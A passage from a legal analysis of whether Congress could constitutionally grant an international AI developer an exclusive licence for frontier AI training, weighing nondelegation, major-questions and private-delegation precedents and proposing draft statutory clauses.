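|---|---|---|---|
| What the agency decides | How to divide a total fixed by Congress | Who may train, and how many | Hurts |
| Earlier programme to follow | The 1990 refrigerant law | None | Hurts |
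| What a losing company can do | Use a smaller share or buy more | Leave frontier training | Hurts |
| Stated standard for choosing companies | None for most allowances | No unreasonable risk | Helps |
| Does the choice of company affect the law's purpose? | Hardly | Yes | Helps |

The monopoly's biggest legal weakness would be the lack of an earlier programme. A judge looking for a natural way to choose AI developers would have no old licensing scheme to consult. If the judge turned to past activity, as Pan did, that would favour companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A new international developer would have no market share, so the reasoning that saved the AIM Act would count against giving it a monopoly.

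The regulator would also have more power than the EPA. The EPA's division of allowances did not change the total amount of HFCs the country could use. A regulator that decides who is eligible also decides how much frontier training takes place, and it could stop all of it by admitting nobody. It would be hard to call that a technical issue. There is also much more money involved. Choice Refrigerants valued the American market for HFC refrigerants at $2.55 billion in 2024, when private investment in AI exceeded $100 billion. Sales and investment are different measures, but under *Whitman* a gap that large calls for more guidance from Congress.

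Companies can sell spare HFC allowances to competitors, but an excluded AI company could not buy the right to train frontier AI unless Congress allowed the licensee to share or sell its rights. Forethought's plan to hire companies as contractors would reduce the harm to some of them, but the international developer would choose which ones to hire.

Statute B has an advantage because it states a standard. Much of Choice Refrigerants' case rested on Congress having provided no standard for most of the allowances, and an excluded AI company could not make that argument.

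A safety standard also gives the regulator a reason to prefer one company to another. A tonne of a given HFC warms the planet equally whoever makes it, so the aim of the AIM Act does not help the EPA choose between two importers. The EPA said it knew of no environmental benefit from basing the shares on different years. AI developers, by contrast, may differ greatly in how well they protect their models from theft or how quickly they can stop a training run, so choosing the more careful developer would directly serve the purpose of a safety standard.

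### Writing a rule for the choice

Choosing who benefits from a scarce permission is a separate task from deciding who is fit to have it, and Congress has to give guidance on both. A driving test shows who is fit to drive, but it would be no help if the government had only one driving licence to give out. Statute B has a standard for fitness but no rule for choosing between fit applicants. Congress could supply one:

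> The regulator shall grant no more than one licence. If more than one applicant is eligible, it shall choose the applicant whose frontier training would create the least risk to public safety and national security.

This should satisfy Kagan's test, because Congress has settled the number of licences and the ground for choosing. Comparing the risks would still take a lot of judgment, and Gorsuch might call that a policy decision. Congress could weaken the objection by specifying how to compare applicants, such as by how long each withstands the same simulated attack.

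The rule has a drawback for supporters of an international monopoly, because an American company might rank first. Other rules would suit them even less. An auction would favour the richest bidder, and a rule based on past market share would favour the companies the law is meant to exclude. If Congress wants the international developer to win regardless of the comparison, it has to name that developer in the law, as in Statute A.

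### What happens to the ban if the company wins?

The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group supporting the EPA, told the appeals court that Choice Refrigerants had nothing to gain from its lawsuit. If the court struck down only the EPA's power to issue allowances, the ban on making or importing HFCs without an allowance would remain, and nobody could get one. Pan disagreed because she thought Congress would never have passed the ban without a way to issue allowances, so the court would have to strike down both.

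An AI company could say the same about Statute B. If the regulator's power to decide eligibility was unconstitutional, the company would argue, the ban on unlicensed training must go too, and everyone could train again. Supporters of the ban would much prefer the opposite result. Pan treated the question as one about what Congress intended, so Congress should state its intention:

> If a court holds the power to decide eligibility invalid, the ban on unlicensed frontier training shall remain in force.

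This clause would also discourage lawsuits, since a company could win its case and still be unable to train. A court might even dismiss the case on the ground that a victory would not help the company, as the environmental group wanted the court to do in *IGas*. But if a challenge succeeded, no one in the United States could lawfully train frontier AI until Congress passed another act.

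## May an international body be the only licensee, and may its decisions bind American firms?

Under Statute A, companies do not compete for the licence because Congress names the licensee itself. But that licensee would be a body that the United States shares with other countries, and most plans expect it to do more than train models. It might also lower the computing threshold, approve other developers or send inspectors into American data centres. Courts would probably accept the body as a licensee, but they are much less likely to accept it as a regulator.

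### Receiving permission and giving it

A licensee receives permission to do something, while a regulator decides what others may do. One test for telling them apart is whether the body's decisions could make a company's conduct illegal.

Under Statute A, the international developer's decisions could not change the legal position of OpenAI or Google DeepMind, however many models it trained. Congress has forbidden those companies to do frontier training, and only Congress can lift the ban. Being the only licensee is a valuable privilege, but Congress can grant privileges, as it did when it set up a single company, Comsat, for international satellite links. An excluded company might have other constitutional objections, but it would struggle to show that Congress had given away any legislative power.

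Statute D is very different because it lets the international developer's council change what American law forbids. Suppose the council has set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and an American company starts a training run half that size. Midway through, the council lowers the threshold to 10²⁵. The company must now stop or break the law, although neither Congress nor any American official has decided that it should stop.

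The other sentence of Statute D lets anyone the council has approved apply for a licence. The regulator could still refuse a company that the council had approved, but it could not license one that the council had turned down, so the council's refusals would bind American firms.

Statute A can raise smaller versions of the same problem, because Congress has to say which body it means and that body may change. If the statute reserved the licence for the international developer "as its members may reorganize it", the members could replace it with a different institution and so choose the American licensee. Congress could prevent this by reserving the licence for the body as the agreement defines it on a fixed date.

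Making a law's start date depend on an international body can also raise a constitutional objection. The Clean Diamond Trade Act of 2003 was to take effect only once the President certified that the World Trade Organization or the United Nations Security Council had given its approval. President George W. Bush thought this would unconstitutionally delegate legislative power to international bodies, so he treated the certification as discretionary. His objection seems overstated, because in *Currin v. Wallace* (1939) the Supreme Court let Congress make rules for a tobacco market depend on the approval of two-thirds of the growers. Still, a drafter could avoid the argument by having the regulator, not the council, determine when the international developer is ready.

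### The methyl bromide case

Few courts have considered whether the decisions of an international body can become American law. The leading case is *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), from the D.C. Circuit.

Methyl bromide is a gas that farmers inject into the soil to kill pests before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. It also damages the ozone layer. In 1997, the countries in the Montreal Protocol agreed that developed countries would stop making and consuming it by 2005, and Congress told the EPA to phase it out. Because farmers lacked good substitutes, the Protocol allowed exemptions for "critical uses", in amounts the parties would set later. The Clean Air Act let the EPA grant these exemptions "to the extent consistent with the Montreal Protocol".

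The United States asked for about 10,000 tonnes for 16 uses. The parties deadlocked in November 2003 but allowed 8,942 tonnes at a special meeting the following March. Of that, 7,659 tonnes could come from new production and imports, and the rest had to come from existing stocks. The parties also said that each country should take its stocks into account and apply criteria they had adopted earlier, which allowed new production only if the country's stocks were insufficient and users had taken every feasible step to use less.

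The EPA's rule allowed the full 7,659 tonnes. It also let farmers without a critical use draw on the stockpile. The agency declined to disclose the stockpile's size, but the evidence suggested it could have covered all the critical uses for 2005. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) sued, arguing that the EPA had ignored the parties' conditions and so had broken the Clean Air Act. The EPA replied that it had kept to the agreed tonnages and that the other conditions were only advice.

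The court at first dismissed the case because it thought the extra health risk was too small to give NRDC a right to sue. On rehearing, it accepted that the rule could cause skin cancer in two to four of the group's nearly half a million members. But NRDC lost on the merits.

Judge A. Raymond Randolph held that the parties' decisions were not "law" within the meaning of the Clean Air Act, so a federal court could not enforce them. The Protocol said that the parties would decide on exemptions but set no conditions for them, which Randolph called an "agreement to agree". The later decisions therefore filled gaps in the treaty rather than interpreting it. Randolph compared them to a case in which the United States, France and Germany sign a treaty to save fuel and later agree at a meeting on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, and he reasoned that nobody would think the meeting had changed American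 traffic law.

Randolph was reluctant to read the Act any other way. If the decisions were law, Congress had either "delegated lawmaking authority to an international body" or allowed changes to a treaty without the President's signature and the Senate's consent. He thought this would raise serious constitutional questions, and he chose his reading partly to avoid them. But the court never ruled that Congress lacks the power to make such a delegation.

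Judge Harry Edwards agreed with the result and wrote separately to stress how limited it was. He reasoned, without relying on the Constitution, that nothing in the Protocol suggested that the parties' later decisions would bind American courts, and that the decisions did not clarify any ambiguous term in the treaty. He left open whether the United States would have to follow an international tribunal's judgment if it had promised in a treaty to accept that tribunal's rulings.

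A court would find it harder to read Statute D in a way that avoids the constitutional question. Randolph could avoid it because the Clean Air Act did not say what legal force the parties' later decisions should have. Statute D states that the threshold "is the figure that the council of the international developer has most recently published", which a court could hardly treat as a political promise between governments. Clear wording protects a statute under the major questions doctrine, but here it would force a court to decide whether Congress may delegate the power at all.

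Supporters of Statute D could point out that Randolph denied legal force to later agreements only "without congressional action", and Statute D would be an act of Congress. But he also doubted whether Congress could constitutionally give such agreements legal force.

### Did the court exaggerate the danger?

The law professor Julian Ku, whose work Randolph cited, welcomed the ruling in *DC Circuit Rejects Delegation to International Environmental Institutions* (2006), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris. He described it as rejecting what the court "suggested would be an impermissible delegation".

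Duncan Hollis, who had been a lawyer for the American delegation at the methyl bromide meetings, disagreed on the same blog. In Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA*, he argued that the court had overlooked a common arrangement in which a decision binds the United States under international law but American courts cannot enforce it. He had never heard anyone at the meetings suggest that the decisions had no legal force. He also worried that the EPA could now ignore the tonnage limits without legal consequences. The criticism is convincing as an account of international law, and it suggests that a drafter could have the United States promise other countries to follow the council's decisions without making them automatically binding on American companies.

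John Knox, another international lawyer, pointed out in a comment on Hollis's post that the Protocol also lets the parties make "adjustments", such as the 2005 deadline, that bind every member without a new ratification. The Clean Air Act's definition of the Protocol includes these adjustments. Congress had therefore already passed something like Statute D, and Randolph's reasoning casts doubt on it. For methyl bromide, however, Congress told the EPA to be no stricter than the international schedule "as in effect on October 21, 1998", so a later decision abroad could not speed up the American phase-out.

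The fullest defence of such arrangements is *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation*, a 2012 note in the *Harvard Law Review*. It defines an international delegation as federal authorization for an international body to create obligations with the force of domestic law. Statute D fits that definition, but Statute A does not. The note argues that courts should review these delegations just as they review delegations to American agencies. Countries sometimes cannot settle every detail in advance, as happened with methyl bromide, and without delegation they might reach no agreement at all. Stricter review would also take the choice to delegate away from Congress and the President.

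The note answers several critics. Ku and Jeremy Rabkin object that American voters have little control over international bodies. Ku would require unusually clear wording from Congress, and Statute D has it. John McGinnis would allow international delegations only by treaty, with the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and not by an ordinary act of Congress. Curtis Bradley would presume that an international body's decisions do not take effect in American law on their own.

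Even under the note's approach, Statute D as written would probably fail. The note accepts that an international body with unlimited power to amend a treaty might lack an intelligible principle. Statute D gives the council no principle, because the threshold is whatever figure the council publishes. Congress could fix that by adding a standard.

The deeper difficulty is that the council is not part of the executive branch, and a standard would not change that. Justice Kavanaugh explained in his *Consumers' Research* concurrence that an intelligible principle matters because an official who follows one is carrying out the law, which is the President's job under the Constitution. That reasoning does not easily apply to a council the President cannot direct. The strongest argument for treating international and domestic delegations alike is practical, and the current Supreme Court may want a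 constitutional one.

### Drugs that an international body adds to a list

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 is closer to Statute D than the methyl bromide exemptions are. Before restricting a drug on its own initiative, the federal government normally has to gather evidence, hold a public rulemaking and make specific findings. But the United Nations Commission on Narcotic Drugs and the World Health Organization manage the lists of drugs covered by a 1961 treaty, the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs. If they add a drug and the treaty requires the United States to control it, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) must do so by order, without those steps. The DEA puts the drug on whichever American list it considers "most appropriate" for meeting the treaty obligation. Possessing the drug without authorization may then be a crime.

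Critics argued in 2023 that this provision goes too far because international officials can cause the government to criminalize something without any American body deciding that it should be a crime. The government could answer that the treaty covers a limited class of drugs and that the DEA still chooses the list and signs the order. But the DEA cannot refuse to control the drug because it disagrees with the international decision.

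The provision has survived for more than half a century, which helps anyone defending Statute D, although courts have paid it little attention. It also shows why having an American official sign each rule would be only a superficial fix. If Congress told the regulator that it "shall" adopt each threshold the council publishes, the official would have no more choice than the DEA has.

### How much governing may outsiders do?

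Courts have much more experience with private American organizations. Under the *private nondelegation* rule, Congress may not give these organizations regulatory power, but they may help an agency that keeps control.

The rule comes mainly from *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936). Congress had let some coal producers set maximum hours and minimum wages for the rest of the industry. The Supreme Court called this "delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the producers making the rules might have interests opposed to those of the people who had to obey them. Congress then passed a new coal law that let boards of coal companies propose minimum prices, which a government agency could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld that law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940).

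The power to reject a proposal also mattered in a long dispute over Amtrak, the passenger railway. A 2008 law required Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration to jointly develop performance standards for passenger trains. Amtrak runs many of its trains on track owned by freight railways, so the standards affected those railways too. If Amtrak and the agency disagreed, an arbitrator could impose a decision on both.

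The freight railways sued, and in 2013 the D.C. Circuit struck down the arrangement. It held that Congress cannot give regulatory power to a private company, even with an intelligible principle to guide it. The Supreme Court set that ruling aside in 2015 because it considered Amtrak part of the government for this purpose. The government owned nearly all of Amtrak's shares, chose most of its board, set its goals and paid much of its costs.

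The case continued, and in 2016 the D.C. Circuit held that the law denied the freight railways due process, because Amtrak had its own commercial interests and was helping to regulate companies that competed with it for track use. Two years later, the court decided that removing the arbitrator would solve the problem, since Amtrak could then do nothing without the agency's agreement. The international developer could have a similar conflict of interest. If it sold access to its models, it would compete with American companies that were still training smaller models, and lowering the threshold could eliminate them as competitors.

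In *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court again allowed an outside organization to help an agency. The private company that estimates the cost of the FCC's phone subsidies has little independence. The FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and forbids it to make policy. The FCC also reviews the company's estimates and can revise them before setting the charge.

The challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the company's figures. Justice Kagan replied that it did not matter how often the FCC changed the figures, because they could not take effect without the agency's "say-so, regardless of how freely given". This helps supporters of an international monopoly a great deal. An American regulator could accept the council's recommendation every year for a decade, and the arrangement could still be lawful, so long as the regulator was free to refuse.

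### The horseracing rulings

Courts still disagree, in a series of cases about horseracing, about how much control an agency needs over a private body that writes rules. In 2020, Congress gave a private non-profit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, power to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The FTC had to approve the authority's rules if they were consistent with the statute, even if it disagreed with their policy. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, for example, the FTC said it could not question the authority's judgment.

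The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court in New Orleans, struck down that arrangement in 2022. Congress quickly gave the FTC power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the rules. All three appeals courts that have considered the amended rulemaking system have upheld it, according to *Off to the Races* (2026), an account of the litigation by the law firm FBT Gibbons.

They disagree about enforcement. On June 11, 2026, in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, the Fifth Circuit struck down the authority's power to investigate, search, fine and sue. Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan acknowledged that the FTC could review penalties afterwards, but he did not think that was enough. He compared the authority to car enthusiasts whom a city allows to stop and fine speeding drivers. They would be enforcing the law, he reasoned, even if the mayor could cancel the fines later. In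 one case he described, the authority fined a vet $5,000 and banned him from practice for 14 months after its investigators found two buckets of a recently banned substance that he had forgotten in his trailer.

The Sixth Circuit had reached the opposite conclusion in December 2025. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025), wrote that the authority "lacks the final say over rulemaking and enforcement". On this view, the FTC can control enforcement by writing rules for how the authority conducts it. The Eighth Circuit also upheld the enforcement system in 2024, but the Supreme Court later told it to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*. FBT Gibbons reported in July 2026 that the Eighth Circuit had not issued a new decision.

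The Supreme Court may have to settle the disagreement. Its docket for *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026) shows that Oklahoma and other challengers asked the Court in May to review the Sixth Circuit's decision. The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority's *Certificate of Compliance* (2026) dates the authority's response to August 28. The Fifth Circuit has put its own ruling on hold.

For AI, the enforcement dispute matters most if the international developer also inspects American data centres. Under Duncan's approach, the developer's inspectors could not search a company's records or fine it on their own authority, even if the regulator could reverse the penalty later. They could probably accompany American inspectors and advise them. Until the Supreme Court settles the dispute, Congress would be wise to leave searches, penalties and lawsuits to the regulator.

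### Is a body of states private?

The private nondelegation cases may not apply directly to an international body. In *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court described the rule as barring "non-governmental entities" from governing. An organization of states is not a non-governmental entity in the ordinary sense, because its leaders answer to governments and it need not make a profit.

An excluded company would reply that only the government the Constitution created counts. In a separate opinion in the Amtrak case, Justice Alito reasoned that private entities cannot exercise legislative or executive power because the Constitution gives those powers to Congress and the President. The same reasoning applies to a council of foreign governments. The concern in *Carter Coal* about opposing interests may also apply, since some members might want to restrict American companies to help their own.

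Supporters would find it hard to argue instead that the developer is public in the way that Amtrak is. Duncan treated the horseracing authority as private, agreeing with a trial judge who had noted that the government neither created it nor appointed its directors. The United States would be only one of several countries creating the international developer, and even if it held a majority of the votes, as in Forethought's plan, other governments would choose the other board members.

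If the council were part of the federal government and exercised significant power under American law, the Constitution would also require its members to be properly appointed federal officers. Other governments would be very unlikely to let the President appoint their representatives. *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* mentions that John Yoo raised an appointments objection to the Chemical Weapons Convention, an arms control treaty.

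A court could also decide that an international body is neither public nor private and needs its own test. The Supreme Court has not said what that test would be, but Randolph's doubts would be an obvious starting point. The safest assumption is that the council may do no more than a private adviser could.

### When the developer chooses its American partners

Under Forethought's plan to use contractors, the international developer would be the only licensee and would also decide which American firms could work on frontier AI.

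Choosing a contractor is not normally an act of government. An airline that buys its planes from Boeing, for example, is not regulating Airbus. If the licence covers contractors and the developer remains responsible for what they do, a company that loses the contract is still subject to the ban Congress imposed on everyone else. A court would probably see the developer as a customer with unusual market power.

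It would be different if the developer could admit companies as members and each member then had its own right to train. A company would need the developer's approval to do something that was otherwise a crime, and that approval would work much like a licence even if it were called "membership". The developer would be deciding who was eligible, as the council does under Statute D.

The securities industry has a similar arrangement. Most firms that trade securities for the public must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. FINRA can refuse or expel a member, but the SEC can review its decision. In 2024, the D.C. Circuit temporarily barred FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC had a chance to review the expulsion. The court thought Alpine would probably succeed in showing that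 a private body could not put it out of business without prior government review.

An American AI company would have a similar complaint if the developer expelled it after it had spent billions of dollars on frontier training as a member. Congress could meet the objection by letting the regulator review every refusal and expulsion, and by preserving an expelled company's rights until the review ended. If the developer thought the company was dangerous, it could ask the regulator to suspend the company's training during the review.

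The developer could also use contracts to regulate other companies, for example by hiring only those that agreed to stop all their other AI research. A customer can ask for exclusivity, but this developer would be using a monopoly that Congress created to restrict work that Congress had left lawful. A company would have a stronger case against the condition if the developer set it for the whole industry than if it negotiated it in one contract. Congress could avoid the dispute by limiting the developer's conditions to security and safety during the training itself.

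### An American official who can say no

Most of Statute D could survive if the council made recommendations and an American official decided whether to adopt them. For the threshold, Congress might write:

> The international developer's council may recommend a new threshold. A recommendation has no legal effect until the regulator adopts it by rule. The regulator may adopt, change or reject a recommendation. The regulator shall set the threshold at the level needed to cover models that could help cause mass casualties.

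The US agency must be able to reject a recommendation on policy grounds. The Fifth Circuit struck down the first horseracing law because the FTC could check only whether a rule was consistent with the statute. The power to change a recommendation also matters, since the agency in *Sunshine Anthracite* and the FTC under the amended horseracing law both had it.

The regulator's silence should not count as approval. In *Consumers' Research*, the phone charge was "deemed approved" after 14 days under the FCC's rules, but only once the FCC had reviewed the estimates and published the charge. If a council recommendation became law because the regulator missed a deadline, no American official would have decided to adopt it. The draft avoids this by keeping the old threshold in place until the regulator acts.

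An American vote on the council would not be an adequate substitute. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, including the United States, adopted their decisions on methyl bromide by consensus, but those decisions still did not become US law. A diplomat who votes for a lower threshold doesn't have to publish a draft, consider companies' objections or explain the decision to a court, all of which the regulator would have to do.

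The last part of the draft is necessary because moving the decision to the regulator makes the ordinary nondelegation doctrine apply again. A law on pollution from ships illustrates the risk. It lets the Secretary of State take "appropriate action" on some amendments to the international shipping convention without another Senate vote. In 2012, Alaska challenged limits on sulphur in ship fuel that the government had accepted this way, but a federal trial court sided with the government in *Alaska v. Kerry* (2013).

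Murray (2025), in *Avoiding Another Kyoto*, doubts that the same procedure could support an international charge on greenhouse gases from ships. The law sets almost no limits on which amendments the Secretary may accept, and the charge would be a major new policy, so the charge might fail under either the nondelegation or the major questions doctrine. Murray also criticizes the reasoning in *Alaska v. Kerry*, where the judge found enough limits on the Secretary's power to make it constitutional but no workable standard for reviewing how the Secretary had used it. The draft avoids that weakness by stating the threshold's purpose.

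*Consumers' Research* also helps the repaired statute. The Supreme Court rejected the Fifth Circuit's idea that a broad delegation to an agency and the agency's reliance on a private company might be unconstitutional together, even if each was lawful alone. An excluded company therefore could not win by combining its objections to the regulator's wide discretion and the council's influence if both were lawful.

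The council's power to approve applicants needs a similar change. The safer course is to let the regulator admit a qualified company over the council's objection, though many supporters of an international monopoly would dislike this. If the regulator could only refuse applicants the council had approved, the council could still keep American companies out. The council's veto would keep a company under a restriction, which distinguishes it from the veto in *Currin*, a case its defenders could cite. There, tobacco growers could stop a restriction the government had written from taking effect.

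Other countries may not like the repair either, because they would be joining an agreement whose most powerful member could reject the council's decisions at home. The President could promise them that the United States would follow the council, and Randolph accepted that the executive may agree to limit its own conduct within existing law. If the regulator then rejected a new threshold, the United States might break its promise, but American companies could lawfully continue under the old threshold. The promise would also have to leave the regulator a real choice. If the regulator had agreed to adopt every recommendation unread, a company could argue that the council was still making the law.

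The repair also takes time, because each new threshold would need a rule. Agencies can sometimes skip public comment in an emergency, but the regulator could not rely on that for every change. Congress could reduce the delay by writing a schedule of falling thresholds into the statute, so that each scheduled change would take effect without anyone's approval. The regulator would then have to act only when the council wanted to depart from the schedule.

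## May the regulator later open the licence to others?

Congress might have good reasons to give the international developer an exclusive licence and still want to end the monopoly ten years later. American companies might have learned to protect their models just as well, or the developer might have become careless. Congress could open the licence by passing a new act. Statute C would instead let the regulator admit other applicants after five years.

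Congress could word that power in three ways:

A statute could word the regulator's power to admit other applicants by rule in three ways. An open power would let the regulator admit them "as appropriate". An optional opening would let it admit another applicant if it finds that the applicant meets the conditions in section 5. A required opening would oblige it to admit every applicant that it finds meets those conditions.

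Section 5 would list facts, such as that government testers tried for 60 days to steal the applicant's models and failed. Statute C as first drafted lets the regulator choose whether to open the licence to others, and sets one rather vague condition, that the applicant can train "as safely as the international developer".

The international developer would have the strongest motive to challenge a decision to open the licence to others, because it would lose its monopoly. A company might also sue if the regulator rejected it but admitted a rival.

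### Laws that wait for a fact

Congress can make a rule depend on a future event. Lawyers call this *contingent legislation*. An official finds out whether the event has happened, but Congress has already decided what follows if it has.

The Supreme Court first approved such a law in *The Brig Aurora* (1813). In 1809, Congress had banned imports from Britain and France because both were interfering with American shipping. When the ban expired in May 1810, Congress replaced it with a conditional one. If the President proclaimed that one country had stopped violating America's neutral trade, the other would have three months to do the same, or the old restrictions would revive against it. President James Madison proclaimed in November 1810 that France had complied. Britain did not follow, and the government seized a cargo from Liverpool.

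According to *Field v. Clark* (1892), a lawyer in the earlier case argued that Congress was giving a presidential proclamation the force of law. The justices replied that Congress could revive an act "either expressly or conditionally". Historians generally think Madison was wrong about France, which went on seizing American ships, but the Court did not re-examine his finding. A modern regulator could not expect as much trust, because courts now check whether an agency has evidence for its findings.

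*Field* concerned the Tariff Act of 1890, which admitted sugar, molasses, coffee, tea and hides free of duty. The President had to suspend that treatment for any exporting country whose duties on American goods he considered "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable". The Act fixed the duties that would then apply, such as three cents a pound on coffee. The Court upheld the law because the President had to order the suspension once he found a country's duties unequal and unreasonable, and could choose only how long it lasted.

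Two justices, Lucius Lamar and Melville Fuller, accepted the 1810 law but not the 1890 Act. They reasoned that Congress had defined the triggering event in 1810, whereas the 1890 Act left the President to judge what was unreasonable. Their objection would also apply to the standard "as safely as the international developer", which requires a good deal of judgment. But they were in the minority, and *Field* remains good authority for a trigger that requires some judgment.

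One of the older laws discussed in *Field* closely resembles Statute C. In 1866, Congress banned imports of cattle and hides from every foreign country, to keep out disease. The Treasury Secretary was to suspend the ban for any country once he determined that its cattle would not spread infection.

Some earlier laws left the President much more choice. Justice Thomas collected several in his dissent in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the tariff case.

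| Year | What Congress let the President do | When he could do it |
|---|---|---|
| 1794 | Stop ships from leaving American ports while Congress was not in session | When he thought public safety required it |
| 1798 | Lift a ban on trade with France | If France stopped attacking American shipping |
| 1799 | Lift restrictions on French trade, and bring them back | When he considered it expedient and in the national interest |
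| 1800 | Lift a new ban on French trade, and bring it back | When he considered it expedient |

Justice Gorsuch answered in the same case that early Congresses usually set the policy on foreign trade and left the executive to find facts or fill in details. That fairly describes the 1798 act but not the acts of 1794, 1799 and 1800, whose standards come close to "as appropriate".

Those acts would still be weak support for an open-ended power over AI training. They all dealt with foreign trade, where both Thomas and the Court, in its older cases, have accepted wider delegations. A company training a model in Texas is not engaged in foreign trade, even if its only lawful competitor is an international body.

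### Temporary drug bans

A better modern precedent is *Touby v. United States* (1991), which concerned the Controlled Substances Act, the same law as the treaty listings. Chemists had been making small changes to illegal drugs so that the official lists no longer covered them. Adding a new drug to a list usually took six to twelve months, so in 1984 Congress let the Attorney General ban a drug temporarily if this was "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety".

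The Attorney General had to consider the drug's history of abuse, the seriousness of that abuse, and the risk to public health. He also had to give 30 days' notice and find that the drug met the ordinary criteria for the strictest list. The ban lasted one year, and six months more if he had begun proceedings to make it permanent.

Daniel and Lyrissa Touby were convicted after agents found a laboratory in their home for making a drug called Euphoria. They argued that Congress must give an agency more guidance when breaking the agency's rule is a crime. The justices did not decide that question. They unanimously upheld the law because Congress had placed "multiple specific restrictions" on the Attorney General, which would satisfy even a stricter test.

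Under the drug law, the Attorney General "may" impose a temporary ban, so *Touby* supports a statute that allows the regulator to open the licence as well as one that requires it to. The power upheld in *Touby* was also more severe, because the Attorney General could turn lawful conduct into a crime, while a regulator using Statute C could only lift a prohibition that Congress had imposed. Even Gorsuch, dissenting in *Gundy*, treated the drug law as much closer to fact-finding than the law he wanted to strike down.

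In *Touby*, Congress had barred direct challenges to temporary bans, and the Court accepted this partly because a defendant could still challenge the ban at trial. If the regulator licensed a competitor, the international developer would have no such opportunity, because it would not be facing prosecution. Congress should therefore let the developer and rejected applicants challenge the regulator's findings directly.

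### When a change is too big

Other cases involve loosely worded powers that Congress gave officials to change a scheme. In *MCI v. AT&T* (1994), the FCC had relied on a power to "modify any requirement" in part of the Communications Act of 1934. That part required telephone companies to file their rates with the FCC and charge only those rates. AT&T had a near monopoly when Congress passed the Act.

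By the 1980s AT&T had competitors in the long-distance market, and the FCC excused all of them from filing. It reasoned that a company without market power cannot overcharge for long, because its customers will leave. AT&T still had to file, and it challenged the exemption in court.

Justice Scalia, writing for five of the eight justices who took part, held that to "modify" is to make a moderate change. He wrote that saying the French Revolution "modified" the status of the nobility would be understatement or sarcasm. The FCC had removed a central requirement for every long-distance company but one, and the exempted companies served 40% of customers. Scalia called this a "fundamental revision of the statute" that might be a good idea but that Congress had not enacted.

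Justice John Paul Stevens argued in dissent that Congress had wanted to control a monopoly and had given the FCC flexibility to deal with change. The number of long-distance companies had grown from 12 in 1982 to 482 a decade later, so making small companies file their rates no longer served much purpose. Stevens had the better policy argument, and even Scalia expressed sympathy for it. But the Court used the majority's reading of "modify" again in *Biden v. Nebraska*.

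A drafter should therefore not rely on a general power to "modify" the exclusive licence. All three wordings above avoid the problem because they expressly mention other applicants. The developer could still dispute the extent of the open power, arguing that "as appropriate" allows the regulator to admit a second laboratory, or a replacement if the developer fails, but not to open the whole industry. A court worried about the lack of guidance might accept that narrower reading to avoid striking the clause down.

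A different objection comes from *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998). The Line Item Veto Act let the President cancel particular spending items or tax breaks in a bill within five days of signing it. President Bill Clinton cancelled a provision that protected New York from a possible debt to the federal government. He also cancelled a tax benefit for people who sold food-processing plants to farmers' cooperatives.

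The Supreme Court held that the President's cancellations had in effect repealed parts of two statutes. The Constitution allows a President to veto a whole bill before it becomes law, but not to remove a section afterwards. Congress had clearly authorized the cancellations, but this did not make them valid, because only a constitutional amendment could change the procedure for making laws.

The international developer could say the same about Statute C. Congress enacted the words "only the international developer may apply for a licence", and the regulator would make them untrue by opening the licence to others. The regulator would need to show that it was acting more like the President in *Field* than the President in *Clinton*. The Court distinguished the two cases on three grounds.

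The tariff suspension depended on a new fact, whereas President Clinton had acted on the same circumstances that Congress had just considered. Statute C's five-year wait makes the regulator's decision easier to defend, because the regulator would judge companies on what they had done since Congress voted. A decision to open the licence a week after the act took effect would be much harder to defend.

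The President in *Field* also had a duty to act once he found the fact. Under the line item veto, President Clinton had to find that each cancellation would reduce the deficit without harming essential government functions or the national interest, but he could still choose not to cancel. On this point, the regulator's power resembles the one in *Field* if the law requires it to open the licence after making a finding, and looks more like the line item veto if opening is optional.

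Finally, the tariff suspension carried out Congress's policy, but Clinton substituted his own. He cancelled the tax benefit partly because he thought Congress had failed to aim it at small and medium-sized cooperatives. A regulator would be vulnerable to the same criticism if it admitted companies because it disliked monopolies in general, but not if it applied conditions Congress had written.

Drafting can remove much of the remaining risk. If Congress writes "*except as section 5 provides*, only the international developer may apply", a regulator that opens the licence to others applies the statute as enacted rather than altering it. A federal trial court accepted a related argument in *Defenders of Wildlife v. Chertoff* (2007). Congress had let the Secretary of Homeland Security waive any law that would slow the building of barriers on the Mexican border. The court held that waiving a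 law did not repeal it, because the law still applied everywhere else. That reasoning fits a regulator that admits one or two companies better than one that admits everybody, because admitting everybody would leave the exclusive licence with no effect.

### Is ending a monopoly a detail or a new policy?

The answer depends largely on why Congress created the monopoly. If Congress reserved the licence because no other developer could keep its models secure, the regulator applies the original policy to new facts when it admits a company that can now do so. The 1866 cattle law worked this way.

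But many supporters of a single developer also worry about competition. They fear that even secure developers would race each other to build more powerful models before anyone knew how to control them. If Congress chose a single developer for this reason, a regulator that admitted every secure applicant would abandon that policy, much as the FCC did when it stopped requiring most companies to file their rates.

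Congress can authorize the regulator to open the licence to others whatever its reason for restricting it, but the conditions must match that reason. If Congress was worried about theft, conditions about the applicant are enough. If it was worried about a race, it also needs a condition about the industry, such as a binding agreement among all licensees to stop training when any one of them detects a specified danger. Congress could instead limit the number of licences, but it would then need a rule for choosing between qualified applicants.

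Another problem with the original wording of Statute C is that its standard moves with the international developer's performance. If the developer improved its security every year, a company might never catch up, even after becoming safe enough for any practical purpose. If thieves stole the developer's models, the standard would fall and a careless company might qualify. Congress could avoid both results by using the standard the developer met on the day it received its licence, or by setting fixed figures.

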